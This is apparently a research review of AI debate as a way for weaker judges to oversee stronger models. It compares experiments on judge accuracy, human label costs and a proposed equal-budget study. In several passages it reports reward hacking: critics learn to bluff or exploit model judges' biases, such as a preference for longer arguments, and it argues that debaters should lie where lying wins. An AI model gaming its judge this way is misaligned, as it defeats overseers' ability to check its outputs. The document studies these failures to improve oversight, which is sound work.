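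### Would something simpler work?

Adding a critic makes training more expensive and complex. Kenton and colleagues ran debate at a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Before adding a critic, a developer would want to know whether a better form of answer-only training could protect the judge.

In one of the two setups tested, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one. This led to faster hacking because the judge favoured qualities other than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to write short, numbered steps that should have been easier to check, but accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

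Constraining the training may be more promising. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a penalty that steers a model away from solutions where small changes in its weights would greatly change its reward. In unconstrained training on school mathematics with a small model as judge, the judge's scores rose but accuracy peaked early. The penalty mostly prevented this, as did a more common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. But that judge could see the correct answer, which made its job much easier than a debate judge's. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to work better than such constraints as models improve, because a stronger policy also makes a stronger critic, but they haven't compared the two.

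Zhou proposes making the judge work out its own answer. A judge told to recompute the answer before deciding still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing cut this to 1.2%. When the training reward came from a judge that had to solve each problem without seeing the proposed answer, hacking did not appear, but the proposer's accuracy did not rise either.

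The method works because a judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. It therefore needs a judge that can solve the problems, and Zhou's judge solved 93% of them. In a test on programming problems, the smallest judge did worse when it had to commit to an answer first, since its own solutions were mostly wrong. Debate is meant for questions that the judge cannot answer, and this method does not work for those. But the judge in the Google DeepMind experiment could solve two-thirds of the problems alone, so rewarding the proposer for agreeing with the judge's own answer would have been a useful baseline.

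## How well do people judge debates, and can a model replace them?

No published experiment appears to have used people's verdicts as the reward while training language models to debate. Anthropic, the NYU team, the MATS team and Google DeepMind all used a model as the judge. The NYU team trained its judge on verdicts that people had given before the debaters' training began.

The evidence about human judges comes from debates in which the debaters were not learning from the judges' verdicts. In the most favourable experiments, people who had not read a story answered 84–88% of questions about it correctly after a debate. People judging factual claims they already had beliefs about were right 58–70% of the time after a debate. Model judges did worse than people on the stories but often better on the factual claims. Nobody seems to have checked whether people and models agree about the arguments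 that debate training produces.

### Two early failures

The first tests of debate on QuALITY questions found no benefit. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers and to pick up to three extracts from the story as evidence. They recruited 194 judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The judges had 90 seconds with the full story. They saw either the story alone, the story and the extracts for both answers, or the story, extracts and arguments.

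Judges were most accurate with the extracts and no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone, so only the extracts helped them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

These verdicts were quick and cheap. In the single-turn experiment, the median judge who saw arguments took 57 seconds. Judges earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a correct answer, or $0.41 on average for a judge who is right 65% of the time. But they had only 90 seconds to skim the story, which left little time for arguments, and Michael and colleagues suspect that this is why the debaters made no difference.

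### Skilled debaters and patient judges

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, removed the time limit and let the judge question the debaters between rounds. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy four months into a seven-month experiment and the mix of participants changed over time.

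Debates were also shorter than consultancies, but by less than the paper suggests. It describes them as 68% as long, which matches the ratio of rounds (2.7 to 4.0). However, debate rounds were longer, with about 1,319 characters of argument compared with 1,004 in a consultancy round. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 3,560 characters per debate and 4,020 per consultancy, so the judge had only about 11% less to read. The judges were paid by the hour, but the paper does not report how long they took.

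Judges also had to say how confident they were. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they gave the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who gives each answer 50% and stops immediately scores −1. The average was −0.89 in debates between people, but −1.24 in consultancies with people, even though those judges were right 74% of the time. Overconfident mistakes are expensive under this rule. Putting 95% on the wrong answer scores −4.3 before any penalty for length.

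When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference. An opponent adds little if the judge can already spot the lies, and GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges of its consultancies were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

### Nine minutes per verdict

Khan and colleagues had people judge debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo using best-of-16 sampling. The judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. Without any arguments, they were right 60% of the time on a separate set of questions.

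The study recruited 30 judges at $35 an hour and kept 21. In training, the judges saw the correct answers to 24 easier questions. The researchers then chose whom to keep without an answer key, based on how often each judge agreed with the others and how well each explained their verdicts. They later found that ranking the judges by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. This result is useful to developers who must pick judges for questions without known answers.

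The project collected 6,476 judgments in more than 1,000 hours, an average of at least nine minutes each. At $35 an hour, that is about $5.40 per judgment. The average includes consultancies and practice questions as well as debates, and the judges also had to write an explanation each time, so a debate verdict without an explanation might take less time.

Even so, the figure makes it clear why researchers train with model judges. The NYU team's two iterations used 20,032 judge calls. At the same rate, people would have needed about 3,100 hours and cost $108,000 to supply those verdicts. (Many of the transcripts shared speeches, which would have saved some reading.)

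Two of Khan and colleagues' findings could reduce the cost of human judgments. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript, so judges don't need to wait while a model writes its next speech. The judges' confidence also helped indicate which verdicts were correct. Discarding every verdict below 75% confidence would leave 65% of the questions, with an accuracy of 94%.

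More careful judges would prevent only some wrong judgments. Khan and colleagues read the debates that people had judged wrongly and found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them. The judge had misread something or missed key evidence in 25%.

### Changing people's minds

A reader of an unfamiliar story has no prior opinion to defend. Two later studies tested people on factual claims they might already have wrong beliefs about, and did not hide a text from them.

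*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the larger of the two studies by number of verdicts, covers 448 debates and 448 consultancies about COVID-19. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, whereas consultancy tended to make them more confident whether they were right or wrong.

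Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online, each of whom judged a single debate or consultancy. The claims came from ten little-known topics in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Someone who believes supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the second answer, which is wrong. About half of the participants started with a false belief like this about the general topic.

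Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. When people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% beforehand, but not significantly better than guessing.

The 16-point improvement is probably an overestimate of debate's effect here. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly at first and 53 later, so the group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If some of them were guessing, their accuracy would have tended to rise toward 50% when they answered again. The final gap between debate and consultancy was about 9 points, and a simple comparison of the final scores gives a p-value of about 0.24 for groups of this size. The researchers also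 wrote the claims themselves and did not have experts verify them. The COVID-19 study is better evidence that debate beats consultancy for people with prior beliefs, since it found a 10-point advantage (p < 0.01) with many more verdicts.

### Are several judges better than one?

Where single judges are already good, combining their verdicts helps a lot. If each judge is right with probability q and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

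q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

For q = 0.88 this is 96%, but for q = 0.61 it is only 66%. Khan and colleagues found a similar gain, raising accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98% by pooling up to about six verdicts per question and giving confident judges more weight. Each judge had read a different debate on the question, so pooling evened out the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'. Six verdicts would take nearly an hour of human time and cost about $32.

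Carro and colleagues report that the accuracy of groups of people who voted after the debate improved from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Most of this improvement came from reading the debate. Individual judges in the same data were right about 61% of the time afterwards, so voting added only between 1 and 4 points. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate and then answered again (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

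Extra model judges cost much less than extra people, but in this study, going from three to seven judges made no significant difference. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority switched sides 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority, whether or not the majority was right. Discussion helped only in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, where it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Sampling one judge model many times is therefore not equivalent to using a human panel.

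### Why did models respond differently?

Carro and colleagues gave similar debates to eight models that were weaker than the debater. Only GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate when it judged without an assigned belief. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Llama 3.1 8B, which the MATS team had used as its judge, also became less accurate, but not significantly.

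This contrast with people is less direct than it seems, because the models already knew most of the facts. Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.9% of the time before reading anything, so it had little to learn. To make the models more like the human participants, the researchers also told half of the model judges to hold a false belief about the topic and half to hold a true one. With those instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, which is close to people's final accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 still did not improve.

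Even these results are hard to interpret, because the prompt told the models to answer from an assigned perspective but revise it if the debate gave them good reason. A model that kept its wrong answer may simply have been following the first instruction. Carro and colleagues also note that in the COVID-19 study, model judges with assigned personas were more accurate than people.

A judge's prior knowledge can hinder training even when it makes the verdicts more accurate. Michael and colleagues warn that a model judge might base its verdict on prior knowledge and ignore the debate. The debaters would then get much the same reward whatever they argued, and would learn little about arguing well.

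### Do people and models agree?

A model judge removes people from the training loop, but the debaters then learn to persuade the model. If human judgment is the standard, the result depends on how closely the model's verdicts match people's, which accuracy alone doesn't show. In Khan and colleagues' tests, people were right about 88% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo about 76%. With two possible answers, they could have agreed on anywhere from about 64% of the debates, if they never made the same mistake, to about 88%, if the model was also wrong on every debate that people got wrong.

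Khan and colleagues come closest to measuring how well a model judge matches human judges. They gave GPT-4-Turbo the same transcripts as the human judges and found that people were underconfident after debates while the model was overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes gave one answer a probability above 98%, then chose the other when the order of the two answers was swapped. It also preferred longer arguments, the same weakness that Kenton and colleagues' critic exploited in early runs.

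People and models may also find different debaters persuasive. Model judges rated GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 at 141, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 at 79 and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16 at −60. By those ratings, Claude should beat GPT-3.5 in about 69% of debates. But human judges were about equally accurate with Claude and GPT-3.5, and more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues infer that people would rank the debaters differently than model judges do. The evidence is indirect because people judged each model only against a copy of itself.

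More encouragingly, human judges in the same experiments still reached 88% accuracy in the main test, where GPT-4-Turbo had selected the arguments they read. Their accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across all the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, some of which used no selection. So choosing arguments that a model scored highly did not obviously make them misleading to people. However, best-of-16 selection applies much less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning.

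Teaching a model to judge like a person may also be harder than teaching it to judge correctly. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people. Training it to output the correct answer raised its accuracy, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning lowered it.

None of the four teams that trained debaters appears to have had people judge those debaters' arguments. The NYU team's check with GPT-4o compared one model with another rather than with people. There are no results from human judges for the mathematics debates used in reinforcement learning, even with untrained debaters.

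Even if a model judge agrees closely with people before debaters are trained, it may not be able to replace them, because training can change how debaters argue. Suppose that people and the model disagree only when a debater uses a certain trick, which at first happens in 2% of debates, so they agree in 98%. If the model favors debaters who use the trick, and training spreads it to half of all debates, agreement falls to 50% even though neither judge has changed.

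As a remedy, Michael and colleagues proposed in 2023 to keep collecting human verdicts as the debaters improve and use them to correct the model judge. Just measuring how often people agree with the model would be fairly cheap. At the rate in Khan and colleagues' study, people could judge 200 debates in about 31 hours for $1,080. If they agreed with the model 85% of the time, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points, so comparing samples of this size from before and after training would probably reveal a 10-point fall in agreement. But people's verdicts are not always the right target. On Carro and colleagues' factual claims, several models were far more accurate than people, so a judge that matched people more closely would have been worse.

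## Does debate need fewer human labels than direct labelling?

Nobody has tested whether debate needs fewer human labels than direct labelling. A fair test would give two groups of people the same number of hours, have one group judge debates and the other mark answers directly, and train the same model on each set of labels. None of the four experiments that trained debaters made this comparison.

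| Experiment | Human labels | Ground truth used in training | Judge calls | Gain | Direct labelling tested at equal cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2023) | None collected | Correct answers to some of 1,586 questions, to train the judge | Not published | Judge accuracy up 4.6 points | No |
| Arnesen and colleagues (2024) | At most 1,611 verdicts, to train the judge | None in the reward, but one side of each debate was correct | 20,032 | Judge accuracy up 4 points | No |
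| MATS team (2026) | None | None | At least 51,200 per run | Proposer accuracy above answer-only training | No |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | None | None | 8 per debate, total not published | Peak proposer accuracy 2.1 points above answer-only training | No |

In the two 2026 experiments, a model acted as the judge, so neither the debate runs nor the answer-only runs used human labels. Debate improved accuracy over the answer-only runs but did not reduce the number of human labels.

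RLVR is the closest thing to direct labelling in these experiments. If people had written the answer key, it would be equivalent to direct labelling by people who never make mistakes. RLVR peaked at 77.3% in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, compared with 74.7% for debate. Direct labelling also needs unusually few human labels in mathematics, because one reference answer can be used to grade every attempt at a problem, however long training lasts. With essays or research plans, people would have to judge each new output.

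### What a more accurate label is worth

Debate could save human labels by making each one more accurate. Suppose that a label is +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong", and that it is correct with probability p, independently of other labels. The average label for a right answer is then p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The random error in an average of n labels shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the signal is about √n × (2p − 1) times as large as the noise. To keep that ratio constant as p changes, the number of labels has to grow as

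n ∝ 1/(2p − 1)²

By this standard result, a developer needs four times as many labels if the labels are 75% accurate as if they are all correct, and 25 times as many if they are 60% accurate. If they are only 50% accurate, no number of labels is enough.

| More accurate labels | Less accurate labels | Less accurate labels needed for each more accurate one |
|---|---|---|
| NYU judge after a debate, 77% | NYU judge after a single consultancy, 68% | 2.25 |
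| NYU judge after a debate, 77% | NYU judge after a double consultancy, 75% | 1.17 |
| People after a debate, 88% | People who saw no arguments, 60% | 14.4 |

The same conversion applies to the 4-point gain from training the NYU debaters. If the gain raised the judge's accuracy from 75% to 79%, each verdict after training was worth about 1.35 verdicts from before. But the NYU judge was a model, so any saving would have been in judge calls rather than human labels.

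The figure of 14.4 comes from experiments with human judges by Khan and colleagues, but it doesn't account for how long each label takes. Their judges spent about nine minutes on each judgment, and nine minutes divided by 14.4 is about 37 seconds. If people can guess an answer in less time than that, the formula implies that an hour of guessing is worth more than an hour of judging debates. That is hard to believe, and the formula probably goes wrong by assuming that errors are independent.

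### Errors that do not cancel

People who guess without reading the story will often make the same mistake, because the wrong answer was chosen for being tempting. More guesses then only make the mistake look better supported. If the errors in any two labels have a correlation of ρ, then n labels are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand labels are worth about ten, and no number of labels is worth more than ten. A model trained on labels for many different questions has a related problem, since it can learn whatever pattern the errors follow, such as a preference for confident answers. With judge hacking, p also falls during training, so the value measured beforehand may be too high.

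Debate can remove some shared errors, because a critic may point out what judges tend to miss, but it can also introduce new ones. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired a 122-billion-parameter Qwen critic with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Two other pairs of models showed the same pattern. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder questions, which would explain part of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges largely accepted the critic's opinion without checking the solution themselves, even though they had been prompted to check it.

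Overall accuracy can also hide a judge's bias towards one verdict, so replacing 2p − 1 in the formula with a − b is safer, where a and b are again the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. The two expressions are equal when the judge makes both kinds of error at the same rate, but a − b is zero when the judge accepts every answer.

### A judge without the text is not a direct labeller

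Another problem with comparing 88% to 60% is that the people who scored 60% had not read the story, whereas paid labellers would have read it.

On a rough calculation, debate would save about 40% of the human time spent on QuALITY questions. A QuALITY story takes perhaps 17 minutes to read, at 4,000 words and 240 words a minute. Suppose readers then answer 90% of the questions correctly, which is a guess. By the formula, 100 of their labels are worth about 111 verdicts from Khan and colleagues' judges. The labels would take 1,700 minutes if each needed a fresh reading, and the verdicts would take about 1,000.

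But someone who has read a story can answer several questions about it. With two questions per reading, the readers' time falls to 850 minutes plus the time to answer, and direct labelling probably takes less time than debate. With ten questions, it takes much less. Debate's advantage would therefore depend on long texts with few questions about each.

Hiding the story also makes any help from a debate look valuable. As p approaches 50%, 1/(2p − 1)² grows without limit, so comparing debate with near-random guessing can produce almost any saving. The formula gives no meaningful answer for GPT-4-Turbo, which scored 76% after a debate and 48% without one.

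### Debate with the same number of labels

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) comes closest to comparing debate with direct labelling using the same number of labels. The researchers did not train the debaters, but gave their debates to a weak supervisor to read. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers, have it label new examples, and train a larger model on those labels. The small model stands in for a human supervisor and the larger one for a more capable AI system.

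Lang and colleagues took at most 20,000 examples for each task and split them in half. The small model, Qwen-7B, learned from the correct answers to the first half and then labelled the second half for Qwen-14B. In the debate version, two copies of Qwen-14B first argued for three turns over whether a proposed answer was correct, and the small model read the transcript along with the question. The versions with and without debate therefore used the same number of ground-truth labels, up to 10,000 per task.

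The table gives the final accuracy of Qwen-14B on three question-answering datasets.

| What Qwen-14B learned from | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from one small model, no debates | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| Labels from one small model that read debates | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Labels from four small models that read different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| Correct answers | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% |

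With a single small model, debate raised accuracy by 0.2 points. Averaging the labels of four small models, each of which read a different debate on every question, raised the gain to between 0.6 and 1.1 points. Four small models that all read the same debate did hardly better than one, so the variety of the debates seems to matter more than the number of models. Four varied sets of one-sided arguments might have helped as much. Consultancy did worse than debate, but the paper does not specify whether the consultancy version also used four models.

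(On a fourth dataset, which concerns people's preferences between chatbot replies, every version scored between 48.8% and 50.8%. Since the two classes were balanced, that is no better than chance.)

Lang and colleagues report the gains as a percentage of the gap between the small model and a Qwen-14B trained on correct answers. On SciQ, the share of the gap recovered rises from 44% to 76%, but the whole gap is only 3.4 points.

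Training Qwen-14B directly on correct answers worked best on all three datasets, by 0.8 to 1.2 points. If that model was trained on no more correct answers than the small one, direct labelling beat debate without using more labels. Lang and colleagues treat this result as a ceiling because they are modelling a future in which supervisors cannot produce such labels for the stronger system. But for a developer whose labellers can still mark answers correctly, it is evidence against using debate. The experiment also tested only one number of labels per task, so it can't show how many labels debate might replace.

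### Checking one claim instead of all of them

There is better evidence that an adversary can reduce the number of checks. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write short biographies and a critic to find mistakes in them. The critic picks one claim that is likely to be wrong, and a program called FactScore checks it against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

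The main alternative, FactTune-FS, checks every fact in every biography. An eight-sentence biography contained around 30 facts, while Wu and colleagues had the critic propose four.

| Generator and length | Checks, every fact | Checks, with critic | Precision, every fact | Precision, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4 sentences | 214,911 | 57,600 | 0.754 | 0.776 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8 sentences | 341,657 | 48,000 | 0.775 | 0.817 |
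| Qwen3-8B, 4 sentences | 168,735 | 38,400 | 0.786 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 sentences | 438,949 | 76,800 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

The critic cut the number of checks by a factor of 3.7 to 7.1, and precision, the share of stated facts that are correct, rose slightly in all four cases. Some of that rise came from the generator saying less. In three of the cases, it also stated slightly fewer correct facts when trained with a critic.

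The saving depends partly on how long the researchers trained the models. With 120 training topics, ten biographies per topic and four checks per biography, one round takes 4,800 checks. All four totals are multiples of 4,800, which suggests the number of rounds varied from 8 to 16.

The RLAC critic cannot win by bluffing, because a program looks up the disputed fact. In a debate, a judge has to decide whether an objection is sound, and the critics in both 2026 mathematics experiments learned to exploit that judgment. The RLAC result therefore supports one part of the argument for debate, that a good adversary can direct scarce checks to where they matter, but only when the disputed point can be settled reliably.

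The checks were also automated. If people did them at one minute each, the largest run with a critic would take 1,280 hours. That is far less than the roughly 7,300 hours needed to check everything, but still more than Khan and colleagues' whole study took.

### Does a critique make the label itself better?

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with answer-only judging but did not train any debaters. In their debates, the critic may agree with the proposer, and it states its view before any rebuttals. The table shows how the judge scored with only the answer and with the answer plus one critique.

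| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Answer and critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 |
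| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 |

The scores are macro-F1, the average of two scores between 0 and 1 for how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong answers. A critique clearly helped in the first four rows. Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight, because their main baseline is a consultancy in which the proposer also defends its answer at length. With gpt-oss on mathematics, full debate scored 0.746 against 0.682 for that baseline, but a judge that saw only the answer scored 0.750. The proposer's defence had lowered the judge's score, and debate only brought it back to about the answer-only level.

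Elasky and colleagues conclude from their code and logic results that debate helps only if the critic classifies answers better than the unaided judge. In the two code pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was at best 0.7 points better than the judge. Where debate did help, the judge's score after reading the critique was within 3 points of the critic's own, so the judge was essentially adopting the critic's opinion. That improves the label only if the critic is sincere, and training a critic to win does little to encourage sincerity.

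A reader commented on the post, fairly, that macro-F1 penalises a judge for accepting too often. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts a random 50% of them scores 0.50 and one that accepts a random 90% scores about 0.40, although both would be right half the time. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures. In the five cases they count as successes, debate beat the longer consultancy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points, and each difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement is therefore real, but smaller than the macro-F1 scores suggest.

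### When does a calibrated model judge save human labels?

If a critique makes a model judge more accurate, a developer may need fewer human labels to use that judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens for one task, estimating what share of a model's answers are right, but does not study debate or training.

The developer can have people mark a random sample of answers. Alternatively, a model can judge a large number of answers while people mark a smaller sample to measure the judge's error rates. Let θ be the true share of right answers. The judge accepts a share q = θa + (1 − θ)b of all answers, so a developer who knows a and b can recover θ as

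θ = (q − b)/(a − b)

Estimates of a and b from a small human sample are uncertain, and dividing by a − b magnifies that uncertainty. For symmetric errors, the magnification is the same 1/(2p − 1)² as before. Two quantities summarise it:

A = [θ√(a(1 − a)) + (1 − θ)√(b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

D = q(1 − q) / (a − b)²

A measures the uncertainty that human labels have to remove, and D measures the uncertainty that more judge calls can remove. If a human label costs c_H and a judge call costs c_L, the model judge is cheaper than direct auditing at the same precision when

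(√A + √(D × c_L/c_H))² < θ(1 − θ)

If judge calls were free, the condition would simplify to A < θ(1 − θ). A judge that fails this test can't save money, however much human labour costs, because extra judge calls never reduce A.

If 70% of answers are right and the judge accepts 95% of those and 30% of the wrong ones, calibrating the judge takes about 5% fewer human labels than direct auditing. Calibration then saves money only if a human label costs at least 3,000 times as much as a judge call. If the judge instead accepts 15% of wrong answers, calibration takes half as many human labels as direct auditing and saves money once a human label costs 18 times as much as a judge call. The savings therefore depend heavily on how often the judge accepts wrong answers, and Elasky and colleagues' critics mostly reduced this kind of error.

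The published figures for Qwen3.5 on code are enough to test the condition on a debate. The proposer was right 73.7% of the time. The judge accepted 86.4% of answers after the longer consultancy, with a macro-F1 score of 0.692, and 79.0% after a debate, with a score of 0.833. We can calculate from these figures that the judge accepted about 95% of right answers in both formats, but accepted 62% of wrong answers after consultancy and 33% after debate.

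With these values in the formula for A, and judge calls treated as free, the judge without a critic would need about 3.7 times as many human labels as direct auditing. With a critic, it would need almost exactly as many as direct auditing, so debate did not save labels even in one of the pairings where it helped most.

Few ordinary model judges pass the test either. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairings. Only six pairings would have saved human labels on the text questions, and none would have on questions with images. For those six to save money, a human label would have to cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. The best result came from GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model, whereas debate is meant for judges that are weaker than the model they supervise. Claude Sonnet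 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct auditing.

Even these figures are optimistic. The calculation assumes that the developer can pick right and wrong answers for people to mark, but nobody knows which answers are right before they are marked.

The condition applies to measuring accuracy, not to training. Knowing that a judge wrongly accepts 33% of bad answers lets a developer correct an average accuracy estimate, but it doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong, and the training reward depends on each verdict. In debate training, the more natural use of the corrected estimate would be to decide when to stop, though each recalibration of the judge would require more human labels.

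### The added computation

Debate needs extra computation, so comparing only the number of human labels would make it look better than it is. In Kenton and colleagues' answer-only runs, each solution used to train the proposer requires generating only the solution itself and making eight judge calls. Their debate runs also generate a critique of the solution and about one further critique to train the critic, for a total of roughly three times as much text and twice as many judge calls per solution. The proposer also needed more training steps to reach its peak.

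Running debates with small models is cheap. The MATS team's 51,200 debates cost about $250, which would pay for only 46 human judgments at the rate in Khan and colleagues' study. If debate saved a few hundred human judgments at that scale, the savings would exceed the computing cost. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments were far more expensive, at roughly $500 per question, which would pay for about 90 human judgments on each question at the same rate.

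Some of the computation may be unnecessary, since rebuttals did not help Elasky and colleagues' judges. They also tested whether debate helps only because it generates more text, and found evidence against this, at least on code. Giving the judge a second independent consultant, which takes roughly as much computation as debate, did not close the gap with debate. Lang and colleagues' method gained less from its computation. It generated 240,000 speeches, from four three-turn debates on each of 20,000 examples, for a gain of about one point.

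### An equal-budget experiment

The missing experiment comparing debate with direct labelling needs a task that people can label directly, but slowly and with some mistakes. It also needs an answer key that the researchers can set aside until the end. Programming problems with hidden tests would meet both requirements.

Researchers would recruit reviewers from one pool and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups would mark the model's answers as right or wrong, using the full problem and whatever tools a paid reviewer would normally have. One group would also read a debate about each answer before deciding. Taking tools or text away from either group would bring back the problem with the hidden story.

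Each group's labels would then train a model judge. The judge trained on direct labels would reward a proposer working alone, and the judge trained on debate verdicts would reward a proposer and critic. Both proposers would start from the same model. The researchers could also run debate training with the judge trained on direct labels. This would need no extra human time and would show whether any benefit comes from people reading debates or just from having a critic in training.

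The budget should be in hours rather than labels, because the two kinds of label take different amounts of time. Budgets of 25, 100 and 400 hours per group would cover a useful range. At nine minutes per verdict, they would be enough for about 170, 670 and 2,700 debate verdicts. The labels for the smaller budgets can be random subsets of those for the largest, so the two groups would work 800 hours in total, which costs $28,000 at $35 an hour. Any human labels used to train reviewers, choose prompts or decide when to stop have to count towards the same budget.

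The experiment should measure the proposer's accuracy on problems held out of training and plot it against hours of human time. If debate reached with 100 hours the accuracy that direct labelling reached with 400, it would have saved three-quarters of the human time. With accuracies near 75%, a test set of 3,750 problems gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point for the difference between two models, and somewhat less if both answer the same problems. Results also vary between training runs, so each combination of method and budget needs at least three runs. That makes 18 runs for the two main methods, which would cost about $4,500 at the MATS team's prices. The direct-labelling runs should get as much computation as the debate runs, in case the extra computation improves their accuracy.

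Direct labelling will probably need fewer human labels than debate where reviewers are fast and accurate. Debate has its best chance of needing fewer where reviewers are barely better than guessing. Because a single task wouldn't settle the question, the researchers should repeat the comparison on problems of increasing difficulty and look for the point where debate starts to need fewer labels.

Kenton and colleagues found that RLVR did worse on new problems when they cut its training set to 20%. A first step that needs no reviewers would be to train RLVR on 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the problems and find the point at which its accuracy falls to the 74.7% that debate reached without any labels. This would show how many perfect labels RLVR needs to match debate on that task, but not how many hours people would need to produce them.

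## Do the results match what theory predicts?

The theory of debate makes three predictions that matter for training. First, honest debaters should win when both sides play as well as they can, even if the judge could not answer the question alone. Second, the judge should need to check very little in each debate. Third, debaters should learn to play well through repeated play, at a speed that depends on the number of games and the number of strategies available to them.

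The evidence supports the first prediction on average in some settings and contradicts it in others, where critics won by bluffing. The second prediction is untested, because the judge read the whole debate in all four main training experiments. The third is mostly untested, because only Kenton and colleagues checked whether their players had stopped improving.

### Honest play should win

Irving and colleagues based the first prediction on complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Their judge can carry out any computation that takes a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. Even one helpful debater lets this judge settle more problems than it could alone. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Finding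 the combination can be very hard, but a debater who has found it only needs to show it to the judge.

Two opposing debaters let the judge settle even harder problems. The honest side wins if it has an opening argument that lets it answer every possible reply, turn after turn, until only a simple check remains. With enough turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

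This theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Lechner and colleagues also doubt that it describes the kind of advantage AI systems will have over people. They think this advantage will probably come more from learning facts about the world that people haven't learned than from solving the hardest computational problems.

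*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) divides the game into two phases, in which the debaters first choose answers and then argue for them. If the right answer beats every wrong one in the argument, each debater does best by choosing it. So the right answer has to win on each question, and an average over many questions can't show whether it does. For example, the NYU judge was right in 77% of debates. If the right answer wins 77% of debates on every question, debaters always do best by choosing it. But if it wins every debate on 77% of questions and loses every debate on the other 23%, a debater free to choose should lie on those.

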